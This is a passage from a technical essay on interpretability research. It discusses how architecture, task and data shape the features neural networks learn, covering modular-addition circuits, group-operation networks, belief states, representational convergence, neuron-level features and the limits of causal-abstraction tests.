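| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
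| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but only narrowly. With p = 113, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one, and a little noise could put the wrong answer ahead. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding several together separates the right answer from the rest.

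The network adds a and b using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The evidence for this account is strong. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the logits, and using it in place of the network's own logits reduced the loss. Removing the five frequencies brought accuracy down to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

These frequencies are the irreducible representations of the cyclic group, and training produced them here without an engineer building in the symmetry. The architecture doesn't require them, either. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) construct weights for a simpler network that also get every sum right but aren't concentrated on a few frequencies. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the best solution by the criterion that training favours does use these frequencies.

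Changing the operation changes the features. The nonzero numbers modulo a prime form a cyclic group under multiplication, but the cycle visits them in a different order than addition does. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before returning to 1. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁶ = 1. Earlier researchers looked for the frequencies of addition in networks trained to multiply, found almost all of them present, and concluded that the algorithm was different and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses a transformer using the frequencies of the exponents instead. It finds only a few of these frequencies in the embedding and shows that the algorithm is again addition on a circle.

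Neither group was built into these transformers, so the group in the features must come from the task or the data. These experiments can't separate the two, because the task is a table of answers and the data are a sample of its entries.

### Adding angles or averaging points

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the algorithm above the *clock* because it adds angles, as a clock hand does. They trained similar transformers to add modulo 59. When they fixed the attention to give both inputs equal weight, the networks learned another algorithm, the *pizza*, which averages the two points on the circle.

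For example, on a 12-hour clock face with 0 at 0° and each hour 30° further on, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction 60°, as does the midpoint between 0 and 4. The midpoint between 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, 240°. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and doubling either direction gives 120° (after subtracting a full turn from 480°), the position of 4. In general, pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, hence the name.

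A network can double an angle without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and a pair of ReLU units can compute each absolute value. Trained networks use more neurons than this, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) analyses their computation as a form of numerical integration.

The pizza has a weakness. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The logit formula contains an extra factor that shows the problem:

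|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. Using several frequencies helps here too, because a pair that is opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network's embeddings, the network got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A clock network with three circles got them all right. When the pizza network's circles were taken one at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits and the clock formula about 75%.

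Zhong and colleagues then mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly fixed attention learned the pizza algorithm, and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to switch to the clock. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to extra width strengthening the linear layers more than attention. All these networks give perfect answers, so the architecture affected how they compute the function without changing the function.

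However, the comparison leaves out most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained. By their strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for future study.

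Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are separate algorithms at all. They grouped the neurons of each network by frequency and studied each group as a whole. Before its ReLU, a typical neuron in the first hidden layer computes

cos(2πka/p + φ) + cos(2πkb/p + ψ),

where φ and ψ are phases that training determines. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the whole group depends on only two numbers, the coordinates of the midpoint, so its activity forms a disc like the pizza's. If the phases are unrelated, the group depends on four numbers and keeps the positions of a and b separately, and its activity forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

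They compared four architectures: fixed attention, ordinary attention, a plain feed-forward network that adds the two embeddings, and one that places them side by side. In the first three, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in a group of neurons, even in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues published. In the fourth, the variation was spread about equally over four dimensions. Results from hundreds of trained networks were consistent with these findings.

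Part of this result follows from weight tying. If a network adds the two embeddings first, each neuron applies the same weights to both, so its two phases must be equal whatever those weights are. Concatenating the embeddings instead gives each its own weights, and the phases were then unequal after training. Ordinary attention doesn't require equal phases, but they were still nearly equal.

The dispute isn't fully settled. Zhong and colleagues found that the logit for the right answer depends strongly on a − b in pizza networks but not in clock networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the hidden activations of clock networks also depend on a − b. Both findings can be true, because the last layer could cancel the dependence in the hidden layer. The two kinds of network would then share first-layer features but use them differently.

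### How many frequencies?

The architecture has a clearer effect on the number of frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that feed-forward networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn every available frequency, or 29 when the modulus is 59. Adding either a second hidden layer or trainable embeddings reduces this to a handful. In these networks, the number of frequencies grows only as the logarithm of the modulus, and it makes little difference whether the modulus is prime.

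They also prove that a number of frequencies logarithmic in p is enough. For p = 113, their formula gives four randomly chosen frequencies at least an even chance of keeping every wrong answer's score at least 10% below the right one's. Nanda and colleagues found five, which fits this well. Since many sets of frequencies work about equally well, the task doesn't determine which ones a network uses.

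McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and 10 is the only number in both sets. Similarly, a neuron with a given frequency responds to a set of possible answers. When the modulus is prime, these sets only approximate those in the theorem, but their overlap still identifies the answer.

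Results across many architectures, depths and moduli are good evidence that the task determines something general about the solution. But the description is abstract enough to include both the clock and pizza algorithms, so it can't be used to predict which one a network will learn.

### Matrices or cosets?

Addition is a particularly simple group operation, because a + b = b + a. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained feed-forward networks and transformers on seven groups, including S₅, the group of reorderings of five objects. Given two of these reorderings, a and b, the network has to output ab, the reordering that results from applying b and then a.

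A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each group element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks look up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them, and score each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹). This trace is largest when abc⁻¹ is the identity, which means c = ab. For the cyclic group, the matrices are rotations and the trace is twice the cosine that Nanda and colleagues found, so the clock is a special case of this method.

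In Chughtai and colleagues' main S₅ network, the traces of two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. One has dimension 1 and indicates whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other is the standard representation, which has dimension 4. The researchers recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden activations. Deleting the directions that carry the standard representation's matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing at random.

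Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, which matched the *cosets* of a subgroup, and they found almost no evidence that the networks multiply matrices. A typical coset in S₅ is the set of all reorderings that send object 5 to position 1.

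A neuron can test for such a coset without multiplying anything. The product ab sends 5 to 1 exactly when b sends 5 to some position m and a sends m to 1. Suppose the neuron's input from a is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which position a sends to 1, and its input from b is the negative of the value for the position b sends 5 to. The two inputs cancel exactly when the positions match, so a total of zero means the product is in the coset. Twenty-five such tests, one for each object and position, identify any reordering.

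Both accounts fit much of the same evidence because, in the standard representation, the trace of the matrix for a reordering is the number of objects that stay in place, minus one. The trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) is therefore the number of objects that ab and c send to the same position, minus one. A network that only counts these objects gives the same logits as one that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices.

Stander and colleagues therefore looked for tests on which the accounts differ. In the coset account, a total of zero is the signal, so the sign of a nonzero total shouldn't matter, and a ReLU loses information by discarding negative totals. They replaced every ReLU with an absolute value in 128 trained networks, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix account doesn't predict. They also found that neurons for the same coset had similar output weights (a correlation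 of 81%), while neurons for different but related subgroups had unrelated output weights, even though such subgroups often involve the same representation. A test of input signs was less decisive. Flipping the sign of both inputs left accuracy at 100% and flipping one reduced it to zero, but multiplying matrices would give the same result, since two minus signs cancel in a product.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes a circuit that combines the two accounts. It uses a *ρ-set*, a finite set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For the standard representation of S₅, one such set consists of five vectors pointing to the corners of a four-dimensional version of a tetrahedron. Each vector corresponds to a coset, so a network can use the geometry of a representation without multiplying two of its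 matrices.

Wu and colleagues tested explanations with *compact proofs*. Such a proof uses an explanation of a network to derive a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy, with less computation than running the network on every input. If the explanation leaves out something the network relies on, the guarantee is weak. This is a stricter test than a correlation, but a strong guarantee doesn't rule out that another explanation would also work.

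The three research teams disagree about how the networks compute, but all of them found structure that comes from the group. A group has several representations, and which of them a network learns depends partly on chance. In 50 runs on S₅ with the same architecture and data, Chughtai and colleagues found that networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. They also found that transformers consistently learned fewer representations than feed-forward networks. So the task determines the possible features, and the architecture and random seed affect which of them a network learns. For one simplified two-layer architecture, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that training almost always leaves each neuron with a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate.

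### Belief states in transformers and recurrent networks

Researchers can separate the task from the data by studying next-symbol prediction, because the task stays the same when the source of the sequences changes.

Suppose a source has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.15 each. It then emits the letter that matches its new state with probability 0.6, or either of the other two letters with probability 0.2 each. An observer who sees only the letters can't know the state, and can at best track the probability of each one. These three probabilities are the observer's *belief state*.

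The observer starts by giving each state a probability of one third. Seeing an A changes the probabilities to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The source may then move, which makes them (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). If the next letter is also an A, the observer applies Bayes' rule, multiplying these by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and rescaling the results to add up to one, which gives about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13).

We can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal that depends only on the source. In 2024, Shai and colleagues found this fractal in the activations of transformers trained to predict such sequences. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have also found it in recurrent networks. Two very different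 architectures therefore learn the same geometry from the same kind of data. Optimal prediction explains part of this, since it requires a network to distinguish any two histories that call for different predictions. But it doesn't require the network to arrange them in this shape.

The architecture does affect how a transformer computes these probabilities. In Bayes' rule, each update depends on the one before, which suits a recurrent network. A single attention layer instead adds up separate contributions from the earlier positions. Piotrowski and colleagues derived the form this sum should take. It starts with the probabilities before any letter appears and adds, for each letter, the correction that this letter alone would justify. In the example, an A that has just appeared raises the probability of state A by 0.267, and this correction is multiplied by 0.55 for each step further back.

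After two As, the sum gives state A a probability of 0.747, close to the exact 0.735. After a long run of As, this estimate approaches 0.93, while the exact value approaches only 0.82. Evidence from successive letters overlaps, so adding the corrections counts some of it more than once.

Trained one-layer transformers matched the derivation closely. Their attention weights depended almost entirely on distance and shrank at the predicted rate. After the attention layer, the activations formed a fractal visibly different from that of the belief states, and the feed-forward layer then turned it into the belief states' fractal. The theory also covers sources that change state so often that a letter's influence alternates between positive and negative with distance. Attention weights can't be negative, so the transformer needs several attention heads to represent this alternation.

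In these experiments, the final geometry comes from the data, and the intermediate geometry comes from the combination of data and attention. They separate the effects of data and architecture most clearly because a theory predicts both shapes and the recurrent networks provide a comparison. But the data sources are very simple, and nobody has a comparable list of hidden states for ordinary text.

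### Do large models converge?

For large models trained on photographs or text, researchers have no exact solution to compare with, so they compare the models with each other. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which says that as models become more capable, their representations become more similar, even across different architectures and between image and text models. They suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, the features of capable models would depend more on the world the data describe than on the architecture.

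The evidence depends on how one measures similarity between networks. A common global measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one network with those in the other. A local measure, mutual nearest neighbours, counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can score higher on these measures even when their representations are unrelated. CKA rises as the networks get wider relative to the number of inputs. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. The local measure is much less sensitive to width. With 1,024 inputs, unrelated networks share about 1% of their neighbours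 by chance, however wide they are.

They correct for both effects by shuffling one model's inputs, so that images no longer match their captions, and repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. The score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed becomes the new zero. If this threshold is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by mutual nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and they call this weaker claim the *Aristotelian* representation hypothesis.

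The correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that calibrating the best match over many layers can by itself remove a trend in CKA, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in both scale and what they compare. Gröger and colleagues partly address this difference with a version of CKA sensitive only to short distances, which showed no alignment after correction.

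Researchers also disagree about what the remaining similarity means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation, and suggests that a stronger version of the convergence hypothesis would need to analyse how models use their representations in tasks.

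Untrained networks are a useful control because any similarity between them can't be due to learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found an average CKA of 0.864 between randomly initialised models and 0.612 between trained ones. It attributes part of the similarity between trained models to their shared transformer architecture. The numbers fit this explanation but don't establish it, since width can inflate CKA and training could replace the initial similarity with a different kind. Because untrained models can also have a high CKA, a high score isn't enough to conclude that two models have learned the same features.

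*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that words on related topics formed clear clusters in three of the four models it tested, but true synonyms that look different did so in only one. It favours the view that convergence is real but depends on architecture, and suggests that the similarity mostly reflects which words appear together in the training text. It notes that models with different architectures tend to have different training data, so it can't separate the effects of architecture from those of data.

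The same problem affects the main evidence for the Platonic hypothesis. The vision and language models that Huh and colleagues compared differ in data and training objective, but they are nearly all transformers, so their similarity is weak evidence about whether architecture matters. Researchers could test the effect of architecture by training several architectures on the same data with the same objective, using many random seeds, and comparing the trained networks with untrained copies. The experiments on modular addition and belief states come close to this design, but no comparison of large models does.

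## Why can an architecture diagram not pick out features and circuits?

To find a feature, a researcher has to find the direction in a layer's activations that represents it. In some layers, that direction could have been almost any other without changing the architecture diagram or the function the network computes.

The simplest case is a hidden layer with no nonlinear function. The network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then multiplies the result by a matrix W₂. For any invertible matrix A,

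W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁).

Replacing the weights W₁ and W₂ with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ therefore leaves the network's diagram and function unchanged, but multiplies its hidden activations by A.

For example, suppose a network's score for a car is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is the evidence for wheels in a picture and x₂ is the evidence for windows. In one version, the two hidden units copy x₁ and x₂, and the output weights are (1, 1). If we rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees, using the matrix with rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), the hidden units become 0.71(x₁ − x₂) and 0.71(x₁ + x₂), and the output weights become (0, 1.41). The output is still x₁ + x₂.

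In the original network, one unit detects wheels, the other detects windows, and the output layer combines them. Switching off the first unit removes the evidence for wheels. In the rotated network, the second unit already detects cars, and switching off the first unit has no effect. A researcher can still find the wheel feature along the direction (0.71, 0.71), but only by looking at the weights. In Para, replacing (W₁, W₂) with (AW₁, W₂A⁻¹) is a reparameterisation that gives the same arrow, so Para has no preferred coordinates for this layer.

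Transformers have much of this freedom in their residual stream, the list of numbers to which each layer adds its output, because the layers read from and write to the stream through matrices.

### What ReLU changes

Applying a nonlinear function to each unit separately removes most of the freedom to change coordinates. A change of coordinates A can pass through a ReLU only if ReLU(Az) = A·ReLU(z) for every z. The rotation above fails this condition at z = (1, −1), where rotating and then applying ReLU gives (1.41, 0), but applying ReLU and then rotating gives (0.71, 0.71).

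The equation holds only when A reorders the units, multiplies them by positive numbers, which the next layer can undo, or does both. If z is 1 at unit j and 0 elsewhere, ReLU must leave column j of A unchanged, so A has no negative entries. Now suppose z is 1 at unit j, −t at another unit i, and 0 elsewhere, where t is a small positive number. The right-hand side is column j of A. The left-hand side is column j minus t times column i, with any negative results set to zero. The two sides are equal only if the columns have no nonzero entry in the same row. Since A is also invertible, it has exactly one positive entry in each row and column.

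Here the architecture does favour one way of describing a layer, and researchers call the neurons a *privileged basis*. (A particular trained network may have extra freedom, for instance among neurons whose inputs are always positive, because ReLU leaves those inputs unchanged.) But the argument holds for every θ, so the neurons of an untrained network are equally privileged. The argument also allows any reordering of the neurons, so the diagram doesn't determine what any of them detects. Training might put one feature on each neuron or spread every feature over hundreds of them.

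### Do features line up with neurons?

For several years, most interpretability researchers thought that features usually did not correspond to individual neurons. Anthropic (2023) described neurons as an unnatural unit for human understanding because many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

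The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, projecting the activations onto its direction gives 1, and projecting them onto either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. This works as long as few features are active at a time. If all three are active, their directions cancel and the activations are the same as if none were. Because superposition would make each neuron respond to a mixture of features, researchers began to train *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned list.

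In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Re-examining the circuit, Cammarata found that no later neuron read that combination back out as a car. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping the model size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of those in the new version's last layer were.

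Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. These neurons' activations can be positive or negative, and each sign is a pole. Many poles that seemed to mix jobs turned out to have an understandable history. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata treats it as a rough guide. It is still far higher than the 1.7% of neurons that an earlier project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, had found interpretable by its most generous measure.

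In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron in a language model always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" both when a text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote one of the Gospels. The neuron responds to unrelated topics but contributes the same thing in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Part of the disagreement with the older view therefore comes from measuring a different property of the neurons.

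In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons matter at any moment. In a model that sends each word to a few specialised blocks called experts, removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis for language models as the features of sparse autoencoders.

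*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, while the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This doesn't contradict the estimate that 90% of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai has yet to test. But even if every neuron has a single clear job, a complete circuit for one prediction may be too large for anyone to read.

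Other studies find limits to interpreting single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image network, neurons describe the activations less well than principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) defines features as small groups of neurons that are active together. In three families of language model, these features steered the model's behaviour better than features from sparse autoencoders did.

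Recent evidence makes it likely that neurons are a much better starting point than most researchers believed in 2023. Cammarata's retraining experiment also shows that architecture can affect how neatly features fit onto neurons. The ReLU argument doesn't predict this result, because both old and new image networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. But a neat fit doesn't determine which features a network has. The neurons for cars or the *Titanic* exist because the training data contained them.

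### Swapping internal states

To show that a network carries out an algorithm, a researcher has to match the network's activations to the algorithm's variables and check that they have the same effects. If they do, the algorithm is called a *causal abstraction* of the network. A common test is the *interchange intervention*, in which a researcher copies part of the network's internal state from one run into another, makes the matching change in the algorithm, and compares the results.

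Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the idea with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. If the bits x₁ to x₄ represent the four objects, a natural algorithm computes B₁, whether x₁ = x₂, and B₂, whether x₃ = x₄, and answers yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

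A small network can do this with four hidden units:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

It outputs yes if h₁ + h₂ equals h₃ + h₄. In the proposed match, B₁ is true when h₁ and h₂ are both zero, and B₂ is true when h₃ and h₄ are both zero. The table shows one interchange intervention.

| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | no |
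| Source input 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | no |
| Base run with h₁ and h₂ copied from the source | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | yes |

The algorithm gives the same result. In the base run, B₁ is true and B₂ is false. Copying B₁ from the source run makes both false, so they are equal and the answer is yes. The match between network and algorithm is more convincing because neither original run gave this answer. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the two give the same answer.

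The test can also rule out an algorithm that always gives the right answer. Suppose a second algorithm compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, and returns yes if the two comparisons agree. On bits, both algorithms return yes exactly when the number of ones is even. But the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0 leave all four hidden units at zero, although x₁ equals x₃ only in the second. If the network used the second algorithm, copying the result of that comparison from these two runs would have opposite effects, but no copying procedure could produce opposite effects from identical hidden states. The network carries out the first algorithm and not the second, and a researcher can establish this only by knowing its weights.

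Groups of neurons in trained networks rarely match an algorithm's variables this directly. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on a richer version of the task, researchers found no groups of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂, but did find matching groups after rotating the hidden layer. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation in two steps. The first changes the coordinates of the network's state, and the second groups the new coordinates into the algorithm's variables. The definition depends on which changes of coordinates one allows.

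### Category theory applied to a trained network

Category theorists have studied causal abstraction too, and here they describe one model with fixed mechanisms, whereas an arrow in Para covers every weight setting. Let L be a step in the trained network, H the corresponding step in the algorithm, and τ the translation from the network's states to the algorithm's. Taking the network's step and then translating should give the same result as translating and then taking the algorithm's step:

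τ(L(a)) = H(τ(a)).

A family of translations is a *natural transformation* if it satisfies this equation for every step. The equation has the same form as the one for equivariance, f(g·x) = g·f(x), but it concerns what a particular network computes.

Researchers have defined abstraction between causal models in several ways. Otsuka and Saigo used natural transformations to compare causal models in 2022, but their definition requires a map between the models' graphs that makes it hard to merge several variables into one, and an abstraction of a neural network usually has to merge many. Rischel and Weichwald's *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) studies how the errors of approximate abstractions behave when one abstraction builds on another. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) defines the overall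 error as the largest error over all interventions considered, so a consistent abstraction is one with no error.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) defines causal abstraction in a way that allows variables to merge, and connects this definition to superposition. When each concept has its own neurons, a researcher can change one concept by changing its neurons. If the concepts lie along rotated directions, the researcher needs to change coordinates first. But when three concepts share two dimensions, no reversible change of coordinates can give each its own independent value. The paper describes training a sparse autoencoder as a search for a natural transformation from this description, in which concepts share dimensions, to one in which every concept is separate.

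Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, give a more general account that covers many earlier definitions, and note that Englberger and Dhami's needs a correction. They also propose a stricter kind of abstraction that requires not only the usual agreement under interventions but also that each mechanism in the algorithm correspond to an identifiable part of the lower-level model. They report that researchers have not agreed on which notion of abstraction suits which situation.

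This work comes closer to describing circuits than the algebra of architectures does, because its equations can be true of one trained network and false of another with the same architecture. But the equations only constrain τ, which a researcher still has to find by studying the network. The equations can also hold for uninformative reasons. For example, in Englberger and Dhami's framework, an "algorithm" with no steps between input and output is an abstraction of every network that performs the task.

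### When the translation does the computing

A small circuit from Geiger and colleagues shows how a translation can add structure that a system lacks. It solves the four-bit task with two internal variables. D₁ records whether x₁ = x₂, and D₂ holds the answer, computed directly from all four bits. The output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁.

We can translate the circuit's state by setting B₁ = D₁ and letting B₂ be true when D₁ and D₂ agree. B₂ is then true exactly when x₃ = x₄, as in the original algorithm. Changing B₁ while keeping B₂ fixed requires changing both D₁ and D₂, and changing D₂ changes the output. Every interchange intervention therefore succeeds, even though changing D₁ alone has no effect and the translation does the part of the algorithm that the circuit skips.

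Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is very general. They study *alignment maps*, reversible functions that turn each layer's activations into new coordinates, which a researcher then groups into the algorithm's variables. If the maps can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that satisfies five assumptions:

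- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output results from at least one setting of the activations.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, an alignment map can recover the exact input from a layer's activations, compute the algorithm's variables from that input, and, after an intervention, set the activations to values that make the rest of the network produce the required output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem covers interventions that copy values from other runs, the kind researchers normally use.

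The theorem does not apply to the four-unit network above because the network breaks the second assumption. It gives the same hidden activations for 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0, so no alignment map can recover the comparison of x₁ with x₃. Large language models probably satisfy this assumption. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely do, if one ignores rounding.

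Sutter and colleagues' experiments go beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. In one task, a language model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went home, and Ben gave a book to" with the name Anna. The algorithm's one internal variable records the order in which the names appear. The experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With a complicated alignment map, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size, although these models can't complete the sentence.

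Accuracy depended heavily on the complexity of the alignment map. The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the first step. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely, and approached perfect only once the model was fully trained.

A smaller network trained on the same-or-different task gave a similar result. With linear maps, accuracy for two of the algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the intermediate comparisons were no longer available there in a simple form. With nonlinear maps, accuracy did not drop, so it no longer gave evidence of where the network makes its comparisons. In practice, the nonlinear maps did not fit every algorithm. Accuracy for one that simply stored the first object stayed near 50%,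 probably because the alignment map was too small.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they may find an algorithm that the network doesn't carry out.

### What could rule out the false explanations?

Limiting the maps does exclude some bad translations. If true is 1 and false is −1, the translation of the circuit with the unused D₁ sets B₂ to the product D₁·D₂, which no rotation can compute. The architecture also gives some reason to use linear maps, because a network's next layer usually begins by multiplying the activations by a matrix. But this is also true of an untrained network, so the architecture can't guarantee that a trained network stores any particular variable linearly.

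Whether networks store variables linearly is again an empirical question. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained language model stored non-linearly, but they cited a counterexample from small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences. These networks encode a symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size. A test that allowed only linear maps could miss this encoding.

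Testing a map on new data is useful. Sutter and colleagues found that accuracy was low when the test sentences contained different names from the sentences used to fit the map. A map that handles only familiar names is a poor explanation of how a model tracks names in general. But an ordinary test on new sentences is too weak, because the maps for random models passed it. Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about which computation a system carries out are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. This gives researchers a reason to prefer one map to another, but they still have to decide which new cases an explanation should cover.

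Untrained networks are a useful control here too. On the Pythia models, the scores of linear maps rose with training, but those of the eight-layer map were nearly perfect even before training, so only the linear maps' scores are informative.

Sparse autoencoders need the same check. Researchers who applied them to transformers with random weights concluded that the usual summary scores often can't establish whether an autoencoder has found complex learned features. This may be because the input data already combine many features in superposition, and a random network largely preserves this structure. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but a good average score isn't enough to identify them.

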